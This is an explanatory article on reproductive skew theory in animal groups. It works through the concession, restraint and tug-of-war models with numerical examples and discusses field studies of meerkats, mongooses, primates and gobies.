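# When unequal power makes hierarchies despotic: reproductive skew theory, from animal groups to human states and dominance-seeking AI

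## What makes an animal hierarchy despotic or egalitarian?

Reproductive skew is the degree of inequality in breeding among members of the same sex in an animal group. Skew is high among female meerkats, because one dominant female in a typical group bears most of the young while the other adult females guard and feed her pups. In banded mongooses, a related species, skew among females is low because several females in a group usually breed at the same time. Reproductive skew theory is a family of mathematical models, dating from the late 1970s, that biologists use to try to explain such differences.

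Cooperatively breeding birds, in which several adults raise the young at one nest, show the same range. In some species a single pair monopolises breeding, and in others all the adults share it. Emlen (1999), in *Reproductive Skew in cooperatively-breeding-birds*, stressed that the term skew only describes this distribution. High skew means that one or a few animals do nearly all the breeding, whether or not they have stopped the others from breeding.

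One animal is dominant over another, the subordinate, if the subordinate regularly gives way in their encounters. Relatedness, written r, is the probability, above the population average, that two animals share a gene by descent. It is 0.5 for full siblings in most animals and 0 for unrelated animals. Because relatives share genes, an animal can pass on its genes through a sister's young as well as through its own. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own offspring plus its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. A female who bears one pup, and whose help lets her full sister raise two extra pups, has an inclusive fitness of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

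Inclusive fitness explains how high skew can arise without suppression, as when parents do all the breeding in a family of birds. A young bird living with both its parents is as closely related to a new brother or sister as to a chick of its own (0.5 in each case), so, as Emlen pointed out, it gains nothing by replacing one of their chicks with its own. Its potential mates at home are also often close kin, and most cooperatively breeding birds avoid mating with close kin.

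In harder cases, the subordinate would gain by breeding, so its outside option, what it would get by leaving the group, matters. Modellers then look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can outcompete. The animals need not calculate anything. If subordinates that stay for a small share of the breeding have higher inclusive fitness than those that set off alone, staying spreads.

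### Two meanings of "despotic"

The terms "despotic" and "egalitarian" come from Vehrencamp (1983), *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies*. She called a society despotic when benefits, above all offspring, go mostly to the dominants, and egalitarian when members share them more evenly. Lifetime costs and benefits are hard to estimate, so behavioural researchers kept the terms but began to classify species by the gradient of the hierarchy, as Hemelrijk (1999) explained in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*. In a steep hierarchy, the higher-ranking animal wins nearly every encounter.

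In this second sense, despotism describes everyday behavior. Sterck, Watts and van Schaik (1997), in *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates*, described despotic females as having clear dominance relations, often marked by formal signals of submission, and usually a linear rank order. Egalitarian females have weak or undetectable dominance relations. They treated tolerance as a separate dimension. In a tolerant group, aggression is milder, subordinates threaten dominants more often, and opponents reconcile more often. Many writers combine the two dimensions, using "despotic" to suggest a steep rank order, one-sided attacks and little reconciliation.

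The evidence that harsh societies have more unequal breeding is poor. Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, assembled 153 data points from 27 primate species, covering births, infant survival, mating and feeding. They expected high rank to bring larger advantages in steeper hierarchies. Steepness had no effect on how closely any advantage followed rank, whichever of four methods they used to calculate steepness. Their test bears on skew only indirectly, because correlations measure how consistently births follow rank, not how unequal the births are. Rank could predict births perfectly even in a group where the top female has four young and the bottom female three.

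The most successful male bonobos sire on average 69% of the offspring, compared with 44% for the most successful male chimpanzees, even though bonobos are reputed to be the more egalitarian species. These figures come from paternity data cited by Toda and Furuichi (2026) in *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*. Their own observations at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, help explain how a casual observer could miss this inequality. Males of every rank copulated about equally often, but high-ranking males had a disproportionate share of the copulations with females who were probably fertile.

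*Social control is associated with increased reproductive skew in a wild mammal* reports that breeding was more unequal in marmot groups that scored higher on an index of social control, which covers indirect as well as direct interactions. A more traditional measure of dominance showed no such relation.

A steep hierarchy can form even when there is no food or breeding to divide. Hemelrijk simulated eight animals on a computer, in a world without either, where each win raised an animal's chance of winning again. A steep hierarchy and one-sided attacks emerged when she increased the effect of a single fight on that chance, while ranks stayed close together and attacks ran in both directions when she reduced it. Her result shows that a steep rank order is weak evidence of unequal breeding, so the two kinds of despotism need to be measured separately. It does not show that real hierarchies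 form this way.

### Measuring skew

Suppose that three groups each contain four adult females, all present for the whole season, and that each group produces twelve young.

| Group | Female A | Female B | Female C | Female D | Variance | Index M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-monopoly | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16.5 | 1.58 |
| Uneven | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| Exactly equal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |

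The last column is the multinomial index, which Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The multinomial index*. With N females, R young in total and equal time in the group, it is

M = (N² × variance) / R² − (N − 1) / R

The first term is the variance in offspring number divided by the square of the average, which makes groups with many young comparable to groups with few. For the near-monopoly it is 16 × 16.5 / 144, or 1.83. Subtracting the second term, here 3/12 or 0.25, removes the inequality that luck alone would produce. If one female had borne all twelve young, M would be 2.75.

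M corrects for luck because chance alone can make breeding uneven. If each of the twelve young were assigned at random to one of the four mothers, with equal chances, no female would have an advantage, but a perfect split of three each would come up only about 2% of the time. The average variance would be 2.25, close to that of the uneven group in the table. Counts of 5, 4, 2 and 1 are therefore not good evidence that one female dominates the others, since they are about what one would expect if rank made no difference. M is zero when breeding is as uneven as chance would make it on average, and negative when the animals share breeding more evenly than that.

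Older indices can mislead when groups differ in size. Nonacs' B, which is widely used, equals M divided by the number of animals when all have spent equal time in the group. Combining two copies of the near-monopoly, so that eight females have 10, 1, 1, 0, 10, 1, 1 and 0 young, barely changes M (from 1.58 to 1.54) but halves B. An earlier comparison of male primates had found lower skew in groups with more males, which would fit the idea that a dominant male loses control as the number of rivals grows. When Ross and colleagues reanalysed the data, from 31 species, using M, the effect disappeared.

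Small samples make differences in skew hard to detect with any index. The same team calculated M for men in three human populations. Skew was clearly higher among the polygynous Kipsigis than among the serially monogamous Afrocolombians. But with only 25 men in the sample of monogamous Emberá, the team could not reliably tell whether skew differed between the Emberá and the Afrocolombians.

Estimates of skew also depend on which groups are counted. Comparative studies often use the percentage of young born to dominant females as a rough measure of skew. *Evidence for a reproductive sharing continuum in cooperatively breeding mammals and birds* objects that these percentages often include groups with only one mature female. She bears all the young because no other female in the group can, so including these groups overstates skew for the species. Skew also varies within a species. Huang and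 colleagues cite data on wild crested macaques, an Indonesian monkey, in which the top male's share of the year's infants ranged from 29% to 100% across groups and years.

### Vehrencamp's argument

Vehrencamp argued that a dominant animal that can monopolise breeding may still stop short of doing so, because it can bias benefits toward itself only up to a limit set by the subordinates' options outside the group.

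A dominant and an unrelated subordinate might raise four young a year together, while apart the dominant would raise two and the subordinate one. If the dominant leaves the subordinate less than one of the four, the subordinate does better alone, and the dominant drops back to two. The dominant can therefore keep at most three. If neighbours fill the good territories nearby, a subordinate setting out alone could expect an average of only a quarter of an offspring a year. The dominant can then keep 3.75 of the four because the subordinate has worse options outside the group, even though neither animal's strength has changed.

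Relatedness has the same effect. A dominant's sister gains from every offspring she helps the dominant raise, so she can do well by staying even if she gets a smaller share of the breeding. The theory therefore implies that dominants should share breeding less equally with relatives than with strangers.

Vehrencamp had presented an early version at a congress in Berlin in 1978, as *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew within populations* recounts, and Emlen reached similar conclusions independently in 1982. Later writers used the language of contracts, with dominants "conceding" breeding to subordinates as an "incentive". Emlen warned against picturing a peaceful settlement, since dominants may establish and enforce the division of breeding by aggression. In these models, he expected more aggression where skew is higher, because the top position is then more worth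 fighting over.

Specialists disagree about how well the theory has done since. Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, reviewed many tests and found that the main predictions rarely held within species, though the theory was better at explaining differences between populations or species. Reeve and Shen (2013), in *Unity and disunity in the search for a unified reproductive skew theory*, defended Vehrencamp's model as the cornerstone of the most general framework available, though that framework was still largely untested. Even if the models get the exact shares of reproduction wrong, they identify what a subordinate's position depends on.

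### Three questions about any hierarchy

Summers (2005), in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, listed four factors that govern skew in the later models: the obstacles to breeding independently, the subordinate's chance of winning a fight, the productivity of the group, and relatedness. The first three correspond to whether subordinates can leave, whether they can resist, and whether the dominant needs them, which can be asked of any unequal relationship. Relatedness differs because it changes how much each party loses when the other does well.

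In Vehrencamp's original model, a subordinate's only escape was to leave the group. How much it lost by leaving depended on the dangers of the journey and on the number of vacant breeding sites relative to the number of animals looking for one. A subordinate surrounded by occupied territories may have nowhere worth going, even if nothing physically stops it from leaving.

In that model, subordinates did not resist, and the dominant lost nothing by dominating them. Later theorists added resistance in two ways. In some models, the subordinate may fight for the top position, so the dominant has to leave it an extra share of reproduction, called a peace incentive, to make fighting not worthwhile. This share grows with the subordinate's chance of winning. In tug-of-war models, the dominant never has full control, and both animals put effort into competing over the division, so the group raises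 fewer young.

These models differ in how much a subordinate's share depends on its option to leave. If the dominant has full control, a shortage of territories directly reduces that share. In a tug-of-war, Emlen explained, the shortage hardly changes it, because the subordinate, by resisting, already wins more than it would need to make staying worthwhile.

However good a subordinate's outside option is, the dominant has reason to make a concession only if it does better with the subordinate than without it. Several field studies have found that helpers make no significant difference to the breeders' success, which seems to remove that reason. Emlen replied that yearly counts can miss the benefit. Parents that do somewhat worse this year because they tolerate a grown son or daughter may gain grandchildren later, when that offspring inherits the territory.

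Dominant animals that need their subordinates' help can also be more tolerant of them in everyday life. Sterck and colleagues argued that where groups of primates fight their neighbours over food, high-ranking females depend on low-ranking ones to join in. Low-ranking females who get little of the food have little reason to fight for it, so high-ranking females should let them feed.

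## How much must a dominant give a subordinate who could leave?

A short formula can express Vehrencamp's argument and also account for relatedness. In 1993, Kern Reeve and Francis Ratnieks published the version that most later models follow. Biologists call it the concession model because the dominant controls all breeding and concedes just enough of it, a share called the staying incentive, to make staying worthwhile for the subordinate.

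The formula comes from Hamilton's rule, by which natural selection favours whichever of two actions gives an animal the higher inclusive fitness. Reeve and Keller (2001), in *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects*, derive it in relative units, with a lone dominant's reproductive output fixed at one. Nonacs and Hager use actual numbers of offspring, which are easier to follow.

Suppose a dominant and a subordinate raise six offspring together (k = 6). Alone, the dominant would raise four (xd = 4) and the subordinate one (xs = 1). The subordinate's share, p, is the fraction of the six that are its own.

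If the subordinate leaves, it has xs offspring and the dominant has xd, so leaving is worth xs + r·xd to the subordinate. If it stays, it has kp offspring and the dominant has the other k(1 − p). The subordinate therefore does at least as well by staying if

k[p + r(1 − p)] ≥ xs + r·xd

When the two are unrelated, r is zero and the condition shrinks to 6p ≥ 1. The subordinate needs a sixth of the offspring, or 0.17, which is the one offspring it could have raised alone. Solving for p gives the minimum share at any relatedness:

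pmin = [xs − r(k − xd)] / [k(1 − r)]

A subordinate half-sibling (r = 0.25) gives up one offspring of its own by staying. The pair raises two more offspring than the dominant would raise alone, and these are worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the subordinate, so it needs another 0.5 to break even. Each offspring that passes from the dominant's share to the subordinate's adds only 0.75, because the subordinate gains one of its own and loses one that was worth 0.25. The dominant must therefore give it 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67 of an offspring on average, which is 0.11 of the pair's six.

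### How much the dominant would tolerate

The same comparison from the dominant's side gives an upper limit. With the subordinate in the group, the dominant's inclusive fitness is k[(1 − p) + rp]. Without it, the figure is xd + r·xs. The dominant does better with the subordinate as long as p is no more than

pmax = (k − xd − r·xs) / [k(1 − r)]

| Relatedness (r) | pmin | pmax | Subordinate's offspring, out of six |
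|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.67 to 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 3 |

A stable group is possible only if pmin is no higher than pmax. When the two are equal, every term in r cancels, leaving k = xd + xs. Whether they are sisters or strangers, the pair must therefore raise at least as many offspring together as they would in total apart, which is five in this example.

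Any share between the two limits leaves both animals at least as well off as they would be alone, and Nonacs and Hager point out that these formulas don't determine which share within that range the subordinate gets. The concession model assumes that the dominant has full control, so the subordinate gets pmin. Among unrelated animals, the whole benefit of living together then goes to the dominant, which has five of the six offspring, one more than it would have alone, while the subordinate has exactly the one it would have had anyway.

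### When there is nowhere to go

Now suppose that every territory is taken, so a subordinate that left would raise no offspring. With xs = 0, an unrelated subordinate's minimum share is 0/6, because it does no worse by staying without reproducing. The dominant still raises six offspring with the subordinate's help and four without it. It could give the subordinate up to a third of the offspring and still gain from the group, but it has no reason to give any.

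The next table gives the minimum share for other values of xs, with k and xd unchanged.

| Subordinate's solitary success (xs) | Unrelated | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Reeve and Keller divide this range by the strength of ecological constraints, meaning anything in the environment that makes it hard to leave or breed alone. Under strong constraints, the subordinate stays without breeding. Under moderate constraints, which for half-siblings here means an xs between 0.5 and 2, it needs a share of the reproduction to stay. Under weak constraints, with xs above 2, the pair would raise more offspring apart, and the dominant does better to refuse the subordinate than to give it the share it would need. When xs is exactly 2, grouping provides no extra benefit to divide,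 so each animal gets what it would have had alone and relatedness makes no difference.

The theory predicts that skew rises as constraints tighten. This depends on how well the subordinate would do alone compared with the group, so a generally harsh environment need not raise skew. If a bad year halves k, xd and xs together, every share in the tables stays the same, but a shortage of nest sites that hurts only animals setting out alone changes the shares.

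Higher group output also raises skew in this model. If the pair could raise eight offspring and nothing else changed, an unrelated subordinate would still need one offspring, but that would be an eighth of the total. A half-sibling would need none, because the four extra offspring its help produced would be worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to it.

### Why relatives get less

In the first table, pmin falls and pmax rises as relatedness increases. A dominant would tolerate more breeding by a relative than by a stranger, because the relative's offspring carry some of the dominant's genes, but it needs to concede less to the relative. In the example, a subordinate related by 0.5 stays even without breeding. A related subordinate will do this whenever k is at least xd + xs/r, which is exactly six for r = 0.5 and eight for r = 0.25.

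Reeve and Keller note that a dominant should therefore choose a relative over a stranger as its subordinate. The dominant's inclusive fitness is 5.5 with a half-sibling in the group, compared with 5.25 if it takes a stranger and the half-sibling breeds alone. The half-sibling has no such preference, because its inclusive fitness is 2 whichever dominant it joins. With its relative, it gets 0.67 + 0.25 × 5.33. With an unrelated dominant, it gets one offspring of its own while its relative breeds alone, which gives 1 + 0.25 × 4.

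This exploitation is limited, because although the related subordinate has fewer offspring of its own than a stranger would in its place, its inclusive fitness is no lower than if it had left. Inclusive fitness would be a poor guide to how well the animal lives, however.

The formula assumes that each animal is equally related to the other's offspring. That fails when the dominant is the subordinate's mother. A daughter may gain as much from a full sibling as from her own offspring, while her mother always gains more from a son or daughter than from a grandchild. Reeve and Keller therefore expect higher skew between mothers and daughters than between sisters. In ants, bees and wasps, the system of inheritance makes a female whose mother mated only once related by 0.75 to her sisters, 0.5 to her own sons and daughters, and 0.25 to her brothers. She does best if her mother produces the females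 and she produces the males, so a colony could have complete skew for one sex of offspring and partial skew for the other.

A subordinate may also receive its staying incentive later. Reeve and Keller treat k, xd and xs as totals expected from now until the group breaks up, so the prospect of inheriting the nest counts toward the incentive. A one-in-four chance of inheriting a nest worth four offspring is worth one offspring, which is what the unrelated subordinate in the example needs. A biologist who counted only this year's young would record complete skew and might wrongly conclude that the subordinate was getting nothing.

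### Groups with more than one subordinate

Most real groups have several subordinates, who differ from one another. *Reproductive Skew in Multimember Groups* (Johnstone, Woodroffe and colleagues, 1999) works out how breeding is divided between a dominant and two subordinates. The dominant still controls all breeding, and each subordinate decides separately whether to stay. What a subordinate gets by leaving is harder to work out than in a pair, because it depends on what happens to the other two afterwards. The dominant may change the remaining subordinate's share, and that subordinate may then leave too.

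How much a dominant must give depends largely on whether the second helper adds more or less to the group's output than the first. In pied kingfishers, one helper greatly improves a pair's breeding success, and a second adds little. A pair of stripe-backed wrens does hardly better with one helper than with none, but much better with two.

In one of their cases, a lone dominant raises 1 offspring, a pair 1.65 and a trio 2.1, while a subordinate breeding alone raises 0.4. All three animals are equally related. The equations give these results, with payments in offspring:

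| Relatedness | Payment to a lone helper | Payment to each of two helpers | Dominant's inclusive fitness with one helper | Dominant's inclusive fitness with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.775 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 1.975 |

In the model by Johnstone and colleagues, the trio is stable when relatedness is low (r below 0.33) or high (r above 0.70), but not in between. At intermediate relatedness, a lone helper stays for very little because its help greatly benefits a relative. With a second helper, each makes less difference, so both need more to stay. At r = 0.5, the total that the dominant must give up rises from 0.15 to 0.70, and it does better with only one helper. In the two-animal model, relatedness did not affect whether a group was stable. The few data available for paper wasps only weakly supported the prediction for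 trios.

The required concession also depends on how closely the subordinates are related to each other. If a mother and two daughters can raise 2.15 offspring together, the mother can keep both daughters by conceding 0.30 offspring to each, provided they are full sisters. If they are half-sisters, she has to concede 0.45 to each, and she does better with only one of them. When one daughter leaves, the mother can cut the other's share and keep the difference. A half-sister gains from that transfer because she is more closely related to the mother than to the other daughter, so she has less reason to stay. Johnstone and colleagues suggest that a breeding female might therefore do well to avoid mating with subordinate males, since she can retain a brood of full siblings with smaller concessions.

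One subordinate's outside option can therefore affect what another receives. When the dominant and both subordinates are equally related, better prospects elsewhere raise a subordinate's own share of reproduction and leave the other's unchanged. When the subordinates are half-sisters helping their mother, and she gains less from the second helper than from the first, better prospects for one daughter can also raise the other's share, up to a point. These results assume that the dominant deals with each subordinate directly, much as the breeding female in a naked mole-rat colony dominates all the rest. In a ranked hierarchy, the dominant might instead set the total share for all subordinates and let the higher-ranking ones divide it. The model does not cover this case.

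For larger groups, Reeve and Keller describe a model by Reeve and Emlen in which all subordinates are alike and each extra member adds less than the one before. A group grows until another member would no longer benefit the dominant or, in families of parents and offspring, the newcomer. When subordinates have poorer prospects of breeding alone, groups grow larger before they stop, and the dominant gives up less reproduction to each subordinate.

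### What the dominant knows

To give exactly pmin, a dominant would have to respond accurately to how well the subordinate could do elsewhere. The subordinate probably knows more about this, because it can visit vacant sites and possible mates out of the dominant's sight and has better evidence of its own condition.

Suppose that in the unrelated pair, half of all subordinates could raise one offspring alone and the other half only 0.5. If a dominant can tell them apart, it gives each its minimum and keeps 5.25 offspring on average. Otherwise, it must treat them all alike. If it gives every subordinate one offspring, they all stay and it keeps five. If it gives 0.5, the better-placed ones leave and it averages 4.75. It therefore does best to give one, which is twice what the worse-placed subordinates would have accepted.

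The dominant's ignorance can also break up groups that would benefit both parties. If the better-placed subordinates could raise 1.5 offspring alone, conceding 1.5 to every subordinate would leave the dominant with 4.5. Conceding 0.5 and losing half of the subordinates would again give it 4.75 on average. So the dominant concedes 0.5 and the better-placed subordinates leave, although each of these pairs would raise six offspring together and only 5.5 apart.

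Olivier, Fawcett and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates*, studied this problem with subordinates whose solitary success ranges from zero to the dominant's own. They varied how accurately the dominant perceives this success, from not at all to perfectly. Dominants never did worse with perfect information than with none, and subordinates never did better. As the dominant's information got worse, groups failed to form with a wider range of subordinates.

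Subordinates sometimes gain when the dominant knows something about them. If those with better prospects elsewhere are only moderately better helpers, subordinates receive the most on average when the dominant has a little information, enough to avoid treating every subordinate as one that would stay for nothing. Subordinates of middling quality then benefit from being distinguishable from poor ones, though those with the best prospects usually do better if the dominant knows less.

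Hiding kinship has a clearer benefit. Olivier and colleagues found that related subordinates do better when the dominant cannot tell how closely related they are, because a dominant gives known relatives a smaller share. Unrelated subordinates are hardly affected. They suggest this may help explain why few species have been shown to recognise kin by their features rather than treat familiar nestmates as kin. This conjecture comes from a model in which each pair meets once, for one breeding season, and neither animal can learn about the other over time.

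Olivier and colleagues cite work by Hanna Kokko showing that if subordinates cannot judge the benefits of staying, dominants that concede nothing can spread and undermine cooperative breeding. A good outside option protects a subordinate only if the subordinate's behaviour depends on how staying compares with leaving.

### Do dominants concede anything?

A dominant can make a concession without bargaining. A dominant wasp, for example, might simply leave some of a subordinate's eggs uneaten. If dominants that eat every egg lose their helpers and so raise fewer young, the tendency to spare some will spread.

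In this model, the two animals can stay together and still be in conflict. Emlen called the reproduction between the least a subordinate will stay for and the most a dominant will tolerate "disputable". Either animal can try to take more of it without making the other better off alone. In the example with k = 6, this range widens from 0.17 of the offspring among strangers to 0.28 among half-siblings and 0.50 at r = 0.5. Emlen therefore expected more aggression among closer relatives if dominants have the control that the model assumes, though their shared genes might suggest less.

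Emlen was replying to the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock, who had questioned in 1998 whether dominants have that control. Clutton-Brock thought open conflict over breeding pointed to a simpler explanation, that subordinates breed when dominants cannot stop them or when stopping them would do the dominants more harm than good. Some breeding by subordinate female wild dogs, for example, is hard to see as a concession, because they escape the dominant female's attacks by giving birth in a separate den and bring their pups back once she is unlikely to kill them.

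Emlen's point that dominants may enforce the division by aggression is a fair reply to the argument from conflict, but not to Clutton-Brock's other point, that incomplete control can produce the patterns biologists had taken as evidence of concessions. In dwarf mongooses, subordinate females bear about 15% of the pups. Older subordinates have better prospects elsewhere and breed more often, at roughly the rate the concession model predicts. But older females may also be harder to suppress, or less closely related to the males in the group. Those that fail to breed may also leave, so that a higher proportion of the older females who remain are breeders.

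Evidence on relatedness has the same problem. A dominant's close relatives are often younger and smaller than unrelated subordinates, and they may have no unrelated mate in the group, so they would breed less even if dominants conceded nothing. Clutton-Brock knew of no clear case of a dominant female vertebrate allowing a subordinate to breed in return for help. If the dominant's control is incomplete, pmin is still the smallest share of reproduction for which a subordinate should stay, but the subordinate's actual share may be larger and will depend partly on how well it can compete.

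## What changes when a subordinate can fight back?

A subordinate that could defeat the dominant can fight instead of leaving. Reeve and Ratnieks included this option in their 1993 model through the peace incentive, the share of reproduction that leaves a subordinate with nothing to gain by fighting for the top position.

They assumed a fight to the death. If the subordinate's chance of winning is f, and the winner then breeds alone as successfully as the dominant would have, fighting is worth f·xd to an unrelated subordinate. Staying peacefully is worth kp, so the subordinate does not fight if its share p is at least f·xd/k. In the earlier example, where a pair raises six offspring and a lone dominant four, a subordinate with a 40% chance of winning needs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 offspring, or 0.27 of the total. That is more than the one offspring needed to keep it from leaving. The dominant keeps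 4.4, whereas a fight would give it 2.4 on average.

The peace incentive matters only when it exceeds the staying incentive. By Nonacs and Hager's formulas, this requires f, the subordinate's chance of winning, to be greater than xs/[xd(1 − r)]. Here an unrelated subordinate needs a better than one-in-four chance. A half-sibling needs a better than one-in-three chance, because killing a relative also destroys offspring that carry some of the killer's genes.

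Most animal contests over a territory do not end in death. *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics* (Buston, Reeve and colleagues, 2007) assumes that the winner keeps the territory and the loser goes elsewhere. If either animal would raise four offspring alone on the territory and one outside it, a subordinate with a 40% chance of winning can expect 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 offspring from a contest, so it will not settle for less than 2.2 of the group's six offspring, a share of 0.37.

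Nonacs and Hager conclude that no separate peace incentive is possible when animals can win the prize by fighting, because the chance of winning already counts toward what the subordinate could get without cooperating. The subordinate is still better off than in the original model, because losing no longer kills it.

Buston and colleagues also showed that an animal should try to evict its partner instead of leaving whenever it would raise more offspring alone on the territory than outside. This holds however closely the two are related and whatever its chance of winning. If contests do no lasting harm, an animal that loses one is no worse off than if it had left. Subordinate clown anemonefish try to evict dominants, even though they almost never succeed. Where contests cause serious injuries, weak subordinates should be less willing to try.

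### The tug-of-war

Animals can also compete over breeding without fighting for the whole territory. Reeve, Emlen and Keller modelled this as a tug-of-war in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies* (1998). The dominant spends a fraction ed of the group's resources on the contest, and the subordinate spends a fraction es. The rest goes into raising young, so the group produces k(1 − ed − es) offspring.

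The subordinate is less efficient at competing, by a factor b between 0 and 1. With b = 0.25, it must spend four times as much as the dominant to pull equally hard. Its share of the offspring is

p = b·es / (ed + b·es)

More effort gives an animal a larger share of a smaller total. Each animal's best effort, given what the other is doing, is the point at which a little more would cost it as much as it gained. For unrelated animals, setting the derivatives of the two payoffs to zero gives

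ed(ed + b·es) = b·es(1 − ed − es)

es(ed + b·es) = ed(1 − ed − es)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives ed/es = b·es/ed, so ed = √b·es. Substituting this into the second equation gives ed + es = 1 − ed − es. The two efforts therefore add up to one half, and the subordinate's share is √b/(1 + √b).

The table applies these results to a pair that could raise six offspring if neither animal competed.

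| Subordinate's efficiency (b) | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Subordinate's share | Dominant's offspring | Subordinate's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Unrelated animals waste half of the possible offspring, however unequal they are. The formulas don't include the subordinate's prospects outside the group, and Emlen therefore argues that a shortage of territories hardly changes the subordinate's share.

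Relatedness reduces fighting much more than it changes each animal's share. With b = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the two animals use about 21% of the group's resources on competing, compared with 50% if they are unrelated, while the subordinate's share falls only from 0.33 to 0.26. A grown offspring living with its parent should not compete at all if the parent's new young are its full siblings, since it is as closely related to them as it would be to its own young.

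Reeve and colleagues also considered pairs in which the dominant has no advantage in skill but controls more of the resources, as might happen when two ant queens with unequal reserves found a nest together. An unrelated subordinate that controls a quarter of the resources can win half of the breeding. If it controls only a tenth, it puts all of it into the contest and still wins about 32%. The dominant could put more into the contest, but it would then have fewer young to raise.

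### Holding back to avoid eviction

In the tug-of-war with b = 0.25, the dominant has two offspring but would have four alone, so it does better to drive the subordinate out if it can. A subordinate that would do badly outside the group therefore has a reason to compete less hard.

Rufus Johnstone and Michael Cant had modelled this restraint in 1999. They reversed the assumption of the concession model, so that the subordinate decides how much it breeds and the dominant can only tolerate or evict it. The subordinate then takes pmax, the most the dominant will tolerate. In the example, an unrelated subordinate takes two of the six offspring, instead of the one it gets in the concession model. If the dominant lost half an offspring by evicting it, the subordinate could take 2.5.

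Relatedness raises the subordinate's share in the restraint model and lowers it in the concession model, so researchers often tested the two as rivals. Buston and colleagues pointed out that in both models, the share of whichever animal controls breeding rises with relatedness, because its relative will tolerate more. Researchers who find that subordinates breed less among close kin have therefore learned something about which animal has control, if the other assumptions hold, but they have not shown that one kind of model is right and the other wrong.

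Real animals may have neither complete control nor a way to settle without losing anything. Cant and Johnstone (2009), in *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*, therefore began with the tug-of-war and asked when a threat to end the group would change it. They borrowed the outside option principle from the economics of bargaining. Under this principle, a threat to leave or evict matters only if the animal making it would do better by carrying it out than by accepting what it gets from competing. Otherwise the threat is not credible, and the other animal can ignore it.

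The result depends on whether each animal does better in the tug-of-war than it would apart. If both do, their outside options don't affect the result. For example, if the pair could raise 14 offspring instead of six, a tug-of-war with b = 0.25 would give the dominant 4.67 and the subordinate 2.33. Reducing the subordinate's prospects elsewhere from one offspring to none would not change those payoffs.

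A subordinate much weaker than the dominant may still be able to credibly threaten to leave. Suppose the pair could raise ten offspring without competition, b is 0.04, and the subordinate could raise one offspring alone. The tug-of-war gives the dominant 4.17 offspring and the subordinate 0.83, so the subordinate would do better by leaving. The dominant can keep it by reducing its own effort from 8.3% of the group's resources to 6.9%. The dominant loses only about 0.01 offspring, because the group uses fewer resources on competition.

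In the original pair, where k is six and b is 0.25, the dominant's threat of eviction is credible. The subordinate must cut its effort from 33% of the resources to about 9% to make the dominant as well off as it would be alone. The dominant's best response is to spend 12%. The group's output rises from 3 to 4.73 offspring, of which the dominant has four and the subordinate 0.73. A subordinate that could raise only half an offspring elsewhere should accept this. One that could raise a whole offspring should leave, because even the reduced competition uses up the extra young the pair could have raised by staying together.

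Cant and Johnstone found that threats matter least in highly productive groups of close relatives, where both parties usually do better together even after competing. Biologists have applied skew models mostly to groups of this kind. Their finding could explain why changing subordinates' chances of breeding elsewhere did not affect how the animals shared breeding in two experiments, one on a social bee and one on a cichlid fish. But the results would also be the same if the animals could not assess those chances.

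### Threats that are seldom carried out

A successful threat of eviction is hard to observe, because a subordinate that holds back is not evicted. A biologist who sees no evictions cannot tell whether subordinates are avoiding them or the dominant has no interest in evicting anyone. Cant (2010) argued in *The role of threats in animal cooperation* that the best test is to make subordinates break the supposed rule and see what the dominant does.

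*Paragobiodon xanthosomus* is a small goby that lives among the branches of corals. Each group has one breeding male, one breeding female and several smaller females that do not breed. The females queue in order of size, and when a higher-ranking fish disappears, those below it move up. Wong, Buston and colleagues (2007), in *The threat of punishment enforces peaceful cooperation and stabilizes queues*, found that fish of neighbouring ranks differ in size by a characteristic ratio, which subordinates maintain by regulating their growth.

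The team then staged contests in aquaria between pairs of fish with different size ratios. Large fish tolerated much smaller ones. When the two were closer in size than neighbours in wild groups, the larger fish usually drove the smaller one out, but sometimes it lost and was evicted itself. A dominant therefore has good reason to act before its subordinate grows too big.

These contests did not rule out that subordinates in the wild stay small because larger fish take most of the food. *The evolution of animal societies*, Wong's (2007) doctoral thesis, describes feeding experiments that tested this. Extra food made subordinates grow faster, so competition for food does help keep them small. But when Wong gave extra food to fourth-ranked fish for 21 days, some ate less and stayed below the limit. The others outgrew it and were evicted.

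The fish that stopped eating provide the best evidence that subordinates hold back in advance. Those that kept growing show that the threat was real and that some subordinates did not hold back. Neither result directly shows how dominants and subordinates divide breeding, because subordinate gobies do not breed at all. Holding back protects their place in the queue and their chance of breeding later.

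Eviction is an effective threat in these fish because a subordinate loses much more from it than the dominant, which loses little. In banded mongooses, evicted females can often return, and dominants sometimes evict females that are not breeding. Subordinate female mongooses show no sign of limiting their breeding before an eviction.

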